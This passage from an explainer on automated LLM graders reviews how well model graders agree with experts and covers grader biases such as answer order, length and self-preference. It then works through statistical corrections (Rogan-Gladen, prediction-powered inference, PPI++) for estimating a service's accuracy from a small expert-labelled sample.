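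Each column uses one dataset and one grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the pattern held when Kumar and colleagues repeated the runs. For an information service, the pattern suggests using a reference answer for questions like "When is my tax return due?" and being more careful with questions like "How should I prepare for my benefits assessment?" For the second kind, a list of facts that any good answer must contain is probably safer than one sample answer.

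Giving the grader passages for a different question also increased false alarms, to 20.9 per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents did much less harm, reducing the share of errors found by at most five percentage points.

Operators who use a grader's comments to revise answers also risk making the answers worse. In one test, programs checked whether answers met requirements such as a word limit. The original answers met 84% of the requirements, but only 70% after a model revised them using comments from a grader that had not seen the requirements. When the model was told to revise the answers without any comments, they met 87%.

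Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, wrote down their predictions before running the experiments. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory. No expert reviewed the grader's verdicts, and any mistakes in the original labels carry over into the results.

### Dietitians, psychologists and lawyers

In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked whether a grader that agrees with ordinary users also agrees with specialists. They wrote 25 questions on diet and 25 on mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 answer each one. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field and explained why. GPT-4 and ten members of the public for each field did the same.

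| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 75% | 72% |
| Grader and experts | 64% | 60% |
| Grader told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Grader and the public | 80% | 80% |

The grader agreed more with the public than with the experts. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train models largely on the preferences of non-specialists. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

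The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis based on a few vague symptoms. The grader often missed such problems, and tended to repeat details from the answers instead of using outside knowledge. It also treated longer answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted short ones that a worried client could follow.

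Telling the grader to act as an expert raised overall agreement by four points but had inconsistent effects on individual qualities. For the clarity of mental health answers, agreement fell from 70% to 40%. The 25 questions were spread over five qualities, so this drop probably rests on about ten comparisons and is weak evidence of a real effect.

The 2024 study used models that are now old, but *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools*, discussed below, found poor agreement between experts and much newer graders. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which proposes a benchmark for medical second opinions, the best of five graders in Williams and colleagues' study matched clinicians on only some of the eleven criteria. *AI Consilium* therefore recommends validating graders separately on each criterion, since a grader may be able to judge completeness but not safety.

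Legal studies are smaller. For *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark in which models write appeal judgments, four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Their agreement with the grader on the category of outcome had a kappa of 0.45, which the paper calls substantial, although researchers more often call that level moderate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared graders with one expert on 30 human-rights documents. Most kappas were between 0.2 and 0.4, with intervals too wide to support a firm conclusion.

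### Simple and elaborate graders

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether building a more complicated grader helps when a basic one falls short. They used four sets of responses that experts had already scored: school essays, answers to specialized biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and chatbots' replies to harmful requests.

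In the simplest method, the grader received the whole rubric and the response in one prompt and returned a score. The alternatives were to have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, to split the rubric into smaller criteria, or to use DSPy software to search for a better prompt. The table shows the average gap between GPT-4.1's score and the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Method | Essays | Biology | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
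|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric in one prompt | 13% | 12% | 4% | 10% |
| Rubric rewritten by a model | 13% | 13% | 13% | 44% |
| Rubric split into smaller criteria | 14% | 14% | 9% | 24% |
| Prompt optimized by software | 20% | 12% | 19% | 47% |

With this model, the elaborate methods never clearly beat the simple one and sometimes did far worse. Dev and colleagues think the optimized prompts failed because the software tuned them on artificial examples that did not resemble the real responses. The report's headline figure, a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error, measures the simple method against older or smaller graders, not against the elaborate methods in the table.

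The simple approach still uses a detailed rubric, with up to 22 items for a single biology question. GPT-4.1 could handle the whole list at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, had an error of 26% with the whole list and 16% when it checked one item at a time. An operator who wants to use a cheap grader should therefore test it both ways.

Dev and colleagues also compared the simple grader with people who were not experts. Its error was 3 points lower than that of three administrative assistants on essays and 1.5 points lower than that of three research assistants on biology, though the biology difference could easily be chance. The grader cost less than a thousandth as much. These results reasonably support using a model in place of untrained graders, as Dev and colleagues recommend, but they provide little evidence about replacing experts.

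The biology set had only 48 answers, and the researchers tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before responding. The error measure also doesn't show whether a grader is too generous or too harsh. A grader that is 12% too generous on every answer gets the same error as one that is 12% too generous on half the answers and 12% too harsh on the rest, but only the first gives a misleading average.

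### When experts disagree with each other

These comparisons all treat the expert label as the truth, which is a problem when experts disagree. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on this. The researchers, from Sovrano AI, had 47 professionals write 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, based on cases they had worked on. Six leading models answered, and two experts independently reviewed every answer. The experts scored five qualities from 1 to 5, marked a checklist of 5 to 10 requirements, and ranked the six answers. The work took over 4,000 hours. A model grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then filled in the same forms.

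The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau between two experts was only 0.34, so they ordered about two pairs in three the same way. The grader's tau with an individual expert was 0.47. Agreement between experts was somewhat higher on the checklist, at 0.43, probably because judging a specific requirement depends less on taste.

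On this evidence the grader looks better than a second expert. Arnal and colleagues reject that reading and argue that the grader's correlation was stronger because it exaggerated the differences between models. Its average scores ran from 2.72 for the weakest model to 4.54 for the strongest, while the experts' ran from 3.04 to 4.14. Their argument is doubtful for the rankings, since tau depends only on the order of the scores, which stretching does not change. A simpler explanation is that individual experts are noisy, and that a consistent grader can track their shared opinion better than one expert can.

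A grader that agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other may still be unsafe, because it can miss severe errors, which are the most important to catch. Suppose experts pass or fail each answer, and each expert is independently right 80% of the time. Two experts then agree on 68% of answers (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that one answer in 20 contains a severe error, and that a grader misses all of these but judges every other answer correctly. It still agrees with an individual expert on 77% of answers (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2).

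The *EuroExec* grader ranked the six models in the same order as the experts, on both the average scores and the checklist. But it gave every model a lower checklist score than the experts did, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. An operator could have used it to choose a model, but not to report how often that model meets the requirements. Arnal and colleagues tested only one grader, on questions they had selected because they were difficult for a language model.

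In a small study, a grader can look better than experts by chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader agreed with individual experts on 68% of comparisons between research reports, and experts agreed with each other on 58%. The study used only 10 pairs of reports, and the 95% interval for the grader ran from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%.

The way researchers combine experts' conflicting labels can change the result even more. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of answers but with the majority of experts on only 51%. The first standard is very easy to meet because when experts disagree on a pass or fail, either verdict will match at least one of them.

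Krumdick and colleagues avoided the problem of expert disagreement by dropping unclear cases, which is sensible for a study of correctness but makes the grader's task easier than in real use. If experts disagree because the rubric is vague, an operator can instead rewrite it and have the answers labeled again. If the law or the evidence is unsettled, the operator can keep the disagreement in the data and check whether the answer tells the user about it. In either case, it helps to publish the agreement between experts alongside their agreement with the grader.

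### Order, length, tone and self-preference

Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but systematic mistakes remain. Researchers isolate systematic mistakes by changing one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the order of two answers affects which one an automated grader prefers. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to a grader in both orders. GPT-4 made the same choice both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. Most inconsistent choices favoured the answer shown first. The usual remedy is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie if the choice changes, which doubles the cost. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. Order does not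 matter when a grader passes or fails one answer at a time.

To test whether automated graders favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. The copies added no new information, yet GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 both preferred the padded version 91% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time, so better models may largely resist crude padding. The dietetics and mental health study suggests that a subtler preference for detail can remain.

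Krumdick and colleagues cite earlier research showing that tone biases graders, but they did not test this themselves. A controlled experiment would compare the pass rates of confident and cautious versions of the same answer, with identical facts. Operators can easily run this experiment on their own grader, and it is worth doing for medical and legal services, where a good answer often has to include uncertainty.

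**Self-preference** is the hardest bias to isolate, because a model that rates its own answers highly may have written better ones. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but Zheng and colleagues did not consider this conclusive. Krumdick and colleagues had labels for correctness, so they could count how often a grader passed wrong answers. On average, graders did this more often with their own answers than with other models'. Reference answers written by experts reduced this gap, but ones the grader wrote itself widened it.

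Some of that gap may come from missing knowledge rather than a bias toward familiar prose. A model that answers a question wrongly probably lacks the information needed to answer it correctly, so it is also likely to miss the error when grading. Using a different company's model as the grader may help with both problems, provided the two models do not lack the same information.

Self-preference persists in newer models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models and clinical specialists compared the same anonymous answers. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its rankings had an average tau of −0.20 with the specialists' rankings, a slight tendency towards the opposite order. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.27 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47. As in *EuroExec*, the model graders reported larger differences between models than the experts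 did.

When the graders were combined into a panel, the average tau was −0.07, well below that of the best single grader. *AI Consilium* likewise reports that panels brought only limited improvement in Williams and colleagues' study. Panel members can share the same errors, and a poor member can worsen the panel's results.

Changes that give the grader better information have been more successful. Besides giving the grader references and sources, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences in the source and required the grader to cite one for each error it reported. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the share of errors found fell by only half a percentage point.

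Asking the grader to solve the problem first can help when it is able to do so. On a small set of maths problems, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the standard prompt. This fell to 6 when it solved the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem separately and then received its solution as a reference. The finance results show the limit of this method, because a grader that cannot solve the problem will grade against its own wrong answer.

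### What an agreement study can support

An agreement study is a good way to choose between graders, provided they all score the same answers, and to find criteria that still need an expert. It is less useful for predicting how a grader will perform elsewhere, since higher agreement may mean only that the answers were better. The grader from the earlier example passes 90% of correct answers and fails 70% of wrong ones. It agrees with experts 82% of the time on a service that is 60% accurate, 87% on one that is 85% accurate, and 89% on one that is 95% accurate.

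The type of error can also change. If a service moves to a stronger model, the obvious mistakes may disappear and leave subtle ones that the grader is worse at catching. The grader's specificity would then fall below the 70% measured in the study, even though the grader is the same.

Most studies also contain too few wrong answers to measure specificity well. In the example, the grader caught 21 of 30 wrong answers. The 95% interval for specificity runs from about 54% to 86%, compared with about 82% to 92% for agreement. If only two of the 30 contained severe errors, the study would provide almost no information about how well the grader catches those. Operators can get a better estimate by adding more wrong answers to the set, as long as the errors resemble those the service makes.

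Agreement between experts and a grader cannot reveal a mistake they share. If both rely on last year's benefit rates, both will pass an answer that uses those rates. Even 95% agreement does not justify reporting a grader's raw pass rate, because the remaining 5% could all be wrong answers that the grader passed.

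## Correcting an automated grader with a small expert sample

If experts score a small random sample of answers that an automated grader has also scored, the operator can measure the grader's bias and remove it from the pass rate. Suppose a model grader passes 91% of 5,000 answers from a benefits service. The operator then has both the experts and the grader score a separate random sample of 200 answers, the calibration sample.

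| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 166 | 4 | 170 |
| Experts fail | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 181 | 19 | 200 |

### Why the raw pass rate is biased

A grader raises the pass rate when it passes a wrong answer and lowers it when it fails a correct one, and these mistakes cancel out only by luck. In the calibration sample, the grader passed 15 wrong answers and failed 4 correct ones, so its pass rate was 90.5%, compared with the experts' 85%.

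The size of the bias depends on the grader's error rates and on how good the answers are. Here sensitivity is 166/170, or 97.6%, and specificity is 15/30, or 50%. The grader passes some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

pass rate = sensitivity × accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − accuracy)

where accuracy is the share of answers that experts would pass. Rearranging gives

pass rate = (1 − specificity) + J × accuracy

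with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. For this grader it is 0.476.

With these error rates, the grader overstates accuracy unless more than 95.5% of the answers are correct. It also understates changes in accuracy. If accuracy fell from 85% to 75%, the raw pass rate would fall only from 90.5% to 85.7%, less than half of the actual decline.

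### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the last equation for accuracy gives

accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for model graders. In the example, it gives (0.91 + 0.5 − 1) / 0.476, or 86.0%.

The formula assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the 5,000 answers as on the 200, and that J is above zero. The two sets can contain different shares of correct answers.

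Its weakness is the division by J, which here more than doubles any sampling error in the top line. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give a large-sample formula for the standard error:

standard error = (1/J) × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + [(1 − *a*) × specificity × (1 − specificity) + *a* × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)]/*n* )

Here *p* is the grader's pass rate on the *N* = 5,000 answers, *a* is the estimated accuracy, and *n* = 200 is the size of the calibration sample. The result is 3.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' version uses the actual numbers of correct and wrong answers in the sample instead of the expected numbers, and gives 3.5 percentage points.

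In this example, ignoring the automated grader and using only the expert labels gives a more precise estimate than the Rogan-Gladen correction. The experts passed 170 of 200 answers, which gives an estimated pass rate of 85% with a standard error of 2.5 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from specificity, which the operator has to estimate from only 30 wrong answers. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the mix of correct and wrong answers in the calibration sample. Under their rule, the sample in this case would have about 63 wrong and 137 correct answers, and the standard error would fall from 3.5 to 3.1. However, finding the extra wrong answers usually requires more expert review.

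Lee and colleagues also work out when the correction beats experts alone. If a grader has equal sensitivity and specificity and the service is 85% accurate, both rates must exceed roughly 91%, even with an unlimited supply of graded answers. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' replies, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

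The corrected intervals can be imprecise, but their stated confidence level is accurate. In 10,000 simulated evaluations at each of 21 levels of accuracy, Lee and colleagues' 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The interval around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at the few levels where the grader's mistakes happened to cancel out.

### Prediction-powered inference

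Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a more direct route. They measure the average gap between the grader and the experts on the calibration sample, and subtract it from the grader's pass rate on the other answers:

accuracy = grader's rate on the 5,000 − (grader's rate on the 200 − experts' rate on the 200)

In the example this is 91% − (90.5% − 85%), or 85.5%.

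To find the standard error, score the gap on each calibration answer as +1 if the grader wrongly passed it, −1 if the grader wrongly failed it, and 0 if the two verdicts match. The sample has 15 gaps of +1, 4 of −1 and 181 of 0. Their variance is 19/200 − 0.055², or 0.092. The variance of the grader's verdicts on the 5,000 answers is 0.91 × 0.09, or 0.082. Then

standard error = √( 0.092/200 + 0.082/5,000 )

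which is 2.2 points. The improvement on experts alone is possible because the gap varies less from answer to answer than the expert verdict does. The expert verdict has a variance of 0.85 × 0.15, or 0.128.

The method needs no assumption about how accurate the grader is or what kinds of mistake it makes. It does require that both sets of answers come from the same population and that the operator choose the grader without using the calibration sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on a range of scientific data. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, for instance, they needed 189 human labels with an image classifier and 449 without one.

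An inaccurate grader can make the estimate less precise. If the grader disagreed with the experts on 15% of answers, with equal numbers of false passes and false fails, the standard error would be 2.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the expert sample alone.

### PPI++ gives the grader a weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by starting from the experts' result and adding only part of the grader's information:

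accuracy = experts' rate on the 200 + *w* × (grader's rate on the 5,000 − grader's rate on the 200)

A weight *w* of 0 leaves the grader out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference. In the example, the grader passed 91% of the 5,000 answers and 90.5% of the 200 in the calibration sample, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers than usual. The weight determines how much of that half-point difference to add to the experts' 85%.

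The weight with the smallest standard error is

*w* = covariance of the two verdicts / [ (1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the grader's verdicts ]

The covariance is the share of calibration answers that both the expert and the grader pass, minus the share expected if their verdicts were unrelated. That is 0.83 − 0.85 × 0.905, or 0.061. The variance of the grader's verdicts in the calibration sample is 0.905 × 0.095, or 0.086, so *w* is 0.68. The estimate is 85% + 0.68 × 0.5%, or 85.3%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Using the variance across all 5,200 answers, as the *PPI++* paper does in its experiments, changes *w* to 0.71 and the estimate to 85.4%.

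| Method | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grader | 91.0% | 0.4 | 90% to 92% |
| Experts alone | 85.0% | 2.5 | 80% to 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 86.0% | 3.6 | 79% to 93% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 85.5% | 2.2 | 81% to 90% |
| PPI++ | 85.3% | 2.1 | 81% to 89% |

In large samples, PPI++ is never less precise than using the expert labels alone. In small samples, the operator has to estimate the grader's weight from few labels, and a poor estimate can make the result less precise. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, when scores are normally distributed, PPI++ improves precision only if the correlation between grader and experts exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.28 for 15. Pass-or-fail verdicts are not normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide, but the grader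 in the example has a correlation of 0.58, well above both.

### Which method is most precise

Chen and colleagues proved that whenever the calibration sample is random and verdicts are pass or fail, PPI++ has the smallest large-sample variance, followed by ordinary prediction-powered inference and then Rogan-Gladen, the same order as in the table. They also showed that no other standard estimator can improve on PPI++ in this setting without further assumptions. When scores are on a scale, a more flexible model of how the grader's scores relate to the experts' can do better than PPI++.

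In their simulations with weak graders, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They treated a random 10% of the votes as the calibration sample, or 41–49 labels per pair. The average 90% interval was 27–30 points wide with PPI++, 35–44 with ordinary prediction-powered inference and 76–96 with Rogan-Gladen, which is too wide to be useful for most purposes. These were hard conditions, because J was below 0.5 for every pair and sometimes as low as 0.14. People were also voting for the reply they preferred, and preferences are harder to predict than whether a deadline is correct.

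An operator with a fresh random calibration sample should therefore use PPI++. The case for Rogan-Gladen depends on how the two methods perform once the sample is no longer fresh.

### What the grader adds

The grader in the example agrees with the experts on 181 of 200 answers, or 90.5%. (Its pass rate on the sample is also 90.5%, but only because it happened to pass exactly half of the wrong answers.) Kappa is much lower, at 0.56, because two raters with these pass rates would agree on 78% of answers by chance. The squared correlation between the verdicts, which determines how much expert time the grader saves, is lower still, at 0.34.

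Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the effective sample size, the number of expert labels that alone would be as precise as the combined method:

effective sample size = *n* / [ 1 − *r*² × (1 − *n*/total) ]

With 200 expert labels, 5,200 answers in total and a squared correlation *r*² of 0.34, the effective sample size is about 296. The grader agreed with the experts nine times out of ten, but using it to score all 5,200 answers added only as much precision as 96 more expert labels would have. Grading millions more answers would raise the effective sample size only to about 302, so further gains have to come from a better grader or more expert labels.

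A search experiment at Amazon showed a similar gain. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated what share of the top four search results were relevant. With labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's grades for 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about the precision expected from labels for 48 queries alone. Using grades for only 3,000 queries worked almost as well and would have cost about $47 instead of $946. Retrieval-augmented generation also involves finding relevant documents, so an information service could use the same method to check its search component.

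Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends using a grader only if its squared correlation with experts is at least 0.4. At that level, each expert label is worth roughly one and a half labels used without the grader. He considers a grader below 0.2 not worth using, because the gain may be close to zero. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

The example falls between the two thresholds, and I would still use the grader.

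At the illustrative prices used earlier, 96 expert reviews cost $1,920 and 5,000 model grades cost $100. Building and checking the grader also takes time, so it might not be worthwhile for an operator who plans to run only one evaluation. Arawjo calls the thresholds rules of thumb and says researchers should weigh the gain against their own costs.

He also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each group being compared, and never fewer than 15. His free software package, evalstats, does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. These minimums are meant to keep the statistics reliable, and are far too small for a precise estimate. At 85% accuracy, an estimate from 30 expert labels alone has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

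A small sample can also mislead when the grader agrees with the experts on every answer. The correction would then treat the grader as perfect, although a grader that errs on 9% of answers has about a 6% chance of getting 30 in a row right. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per group to the sample, one a false pass and the other a false fail, and disclosing that they were added.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias to get more out of few labels. They estimate the service's failure rate and the grader's error rates together, restricting the error rates to ranges that are plausible given the expert labels so that a handful of unusual labels can't produce an absurd estimate. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, roughly the gain from having 10% more labels.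 A version that handled answers separately according to the grader's confidence reduced it by up to 30%. These gains are useful, but an operator who has to defend a published accuracy figure may reasonably prefer a method without built-in bias.

### High agreement does not make raw scores safe

Operators often want to compare two versions of a service or two groups of users. If the grader is slightly more lenient with one than the other, it will show a difference where none exists, which statisticians call a false positive.

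Arawjo demonstrates this with 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the models agreed with the raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually describe as substantial agreement. Yet a standard test on the models' scores showed a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002). On a scale from 1 to 5, the models had scored essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high and those on another about 0.06 points too low.

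After a correction based on prediction-powered inference, the difference between topics was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of labelled essays. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of them, the rate expected by chance.

In simulations of biased graders, higher agreement sometimes led to more false positives. For scores on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent grader has little random noise to hide a small bias, so the test mistakes the bias for a real difference. For pass-or-fail verdicts, higher kappa did reduce the risk, but at a kappa of 0.81 the false positive rate was still about 37% instead of the intended 5%. Operators should therefore apply the correction even when agreement is high.

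### When the service or its questions change

All of these methods assume that the calibration sample still represents the answers being graded. An operator who replaces the language model, rewrites the guidance or attracts a new group of users can break this assumption without noticing.

The table shows what each method would report, ignoring sampling error, if the operator kept using the old 200 labels. In the middle row, accuracy drops but the grader's error rates stay the same. In the last row, accuracy stays the same but the wrong answers become subtler, so the grader catches 30% of them instead of 50%.

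| Change since calibration | True accuracy | Raw grader | Rogan-Gladen | Prediction-powered inference | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 90.5% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| More wrong answers | 75% | 85.7% | 75% | 80.2% | 81.8% |
| Subtler errors | 85% | 93.5% | 91.3% | 88% | 87% |

Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because of cases like the middle row, where only it gives the right answer. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old gap of 5.5 points, but the gap is now more than 10 points because the grader has more wrong answers to pass by mistake. PPI++ does even worse because it gives some weight to the experts' outdated result. The order is reversed in the last row, where Rogan-Gladen does worst because dividing by J magnifies the change in specificity.

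The choice between the methods therefore depends on whether a grader's error rates stay stable when the service changes, and the evidence suggests that they often do not. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. One of the graders, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler used one set of calibration labels for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected scores put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the error much larger.

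PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises caution about every estimate made with a grader this weak.

He recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals. A large difference is a clear warning against sharing labels, but sharing can still be unsafe when the difference is small. In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind.

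A grader's error rates can also shift when answers become longer or more complicated. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis of AI agents that carry out tasks on websites, in which three graders recognized 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of the records but 18–48% in the longest third. An agent that takes longer routes would therefore look worse than it is, even if the agent's identity is hidden from the grader. Information services could have the same problem if, for example, a new model gives longer answers or more users ask about several benefits at once.

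The most reliable remedy is to have experts label a new random sample from the changed service. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for all four agents was wrong by as much as 24.5 points and never ranked them all correctly in 250 runs. Random expert audits of each agent, combined with a method closely related to prediction-powered inference, kept the average error below 0.3 points.

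Changing the grader takes less work than changing the service, because the operator can run the new grader on answers that experts have already labelled and recalculate the correction. This works as long as those answers still represent what the service produces.

Operators who check results continuously face a further problem, because an ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after every answer up to 3,000. The ordinary intervals contained the true value at every look in only 53.5% of the audits, compared with 99.5% for confidence sequences, which are intervals designed for repeated checking. Operators need confidence sequences if they stop an audit as soon as the result looks good enough, but may not need these wider intervals if they report once a quarter on a new sample. Confidence sequences also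 assume that the service stays the same during the audit.

### Samples that are not random, tuned graders and unreliable experts

To find mistakes quickly, an operator might have experts review 100 answers that the grader passed and 100 that it failed. With the grader in the example, the experts would accept about 92 of the passed answers and 21 of the failed ones. If the operator treated these 200 answers as a random sample, the estimated accuracy would be 97% with prediction-powered inference and an impossible 113% with Rogan-Gladen.

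The operator can correct the estimate from this sample because the grader passed 91% of the 5,000 answers and failed 9%. Weighting the two groups' rates by these shares gives 0.91 × 91.7% + 0.09 × 21.1%, or 85.4%. The same approach works whenever the operator knows each answer's chance of selection. It does not work for a sample of complaints, or of answers that reviewers found interesting, because nobody knows those chances. The software should therefore draw the sample before anyone reads the answers.

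Tuning the grader on the calibration sample makes the correction too small. Suppose the operator adds 5 of the 15 wrongly passed answers to the grader's prompt as examples, and the grader then gets those 5 right but does no better on other answers. The measured bias drops from 5.5 points to 3, and the prediction-powered inference estimate is 88% instead of 85.5%. Arawjo warns that even informal changes, such as reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt, have this effect, so the rule of tuning on separate labels applies here too.

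No statistical method can correct mistakes in the expert labels, and even random errors bias the estimate. Suppose the service is 85% accurate and experts give the wrong verdict on 5% of answers, whether the answer is right or wrong. They would pass only 81.5% of answers, because they would fail more correct answers by mistake than they would pass wrong ones. Adding more labels would make the estimate more precise, but it would still center on 81.5%.

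A second expert can catch many of these slips, with a third deciding when the first two disagree, but this at least doubles the cost of each label. An operator with a fixed budget would then have 100 checked labels instead of 200 single ones, and the standard error of an estimate based on expert labels alone would rise from 2.5 to 3.6 points. The second review is still worthwhile if single verdicts are wrong as often as 5% of the time, because it removes a 3.5-point bias and adds less than that in sampling error.

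## How many expert reviews are needed and where to spend them

The correction formulas give the precision of an estimate from 200 expert reviews. An operator can also choose the precision first and use the formulas to calculate how many reviews are needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for this. Kim objects to the common practice of having experts label a convenience sample, checking that the grader agrees with them, and then discarding their labels and relying on the grader. In Kim's two-stage design, the grader scores every answer, experts score a random fraction, and the final estimate uses both sets of scores.

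### From precision to number of reviews

Suppose an operator wants the precision that *m* expert reviews would give without a grader. The grader scores *N* answers, experts review a share *q* of them, and *r*² is the squared correlation between the expert verdict and the best prediction of it from the grade. The design reaches the target when

1/*m* = (1/*N*) × [1 + (1/*q* − 1) × (1 − *r*²)]

The 1 in the brackets stands for the sampling error that would remain if experts reviewed all *N* answers. The rest is the extra error from reviewing only some of them, which is smaller when the grader predicts the experts well. Solving for the number of reviews, *q* × *N*, gives

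reviews needed = *m* × (1 − *r*²) / (1 − *r*² × *m*/*N*)

This is the same relationship as Arawjo's formula for the effective sample size, rearranged.

In Kim's example, an investigator wants the precision of 200 expert reviews and has a grader with a squared correlation of 0.7. With 2,000 graded answers, the formula gives 200 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.1), or 65 reviews. If the investigator can get 100 reviews, 400 graded answers are enough. The table gives the number of reviews for other cases.

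| Squared correlation | 400 graded answers | 2,000 | 5,000 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 178 | 163 | 161 | 160 |
| 0.34 | 159 | 137 | 134 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 105 | 102 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92 | 65 | 62 | 60 |

The last column gives the minimum number of reviews, *m* × (1 − *r*²), however many answers are graded. Most of the benefit of grading comes from the first few thousand grades. The benefits-service grader from the previous section had a squared correlation of 0.34, so an operator using it still needs at least 132 reviews to match 200 reviews without it.

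Kim's 0.7 is hard to reach. On a service that is 85% accurate, a grader that passes the same share of answers as the experts would have to agree with them on about 96% of answers. But Kim also points out that a grader can be useful without high agreement. Even at 0.2, it saves about a fifth of the reviews, and the operator can use the formula to calculate how much improving the grader would be worth.

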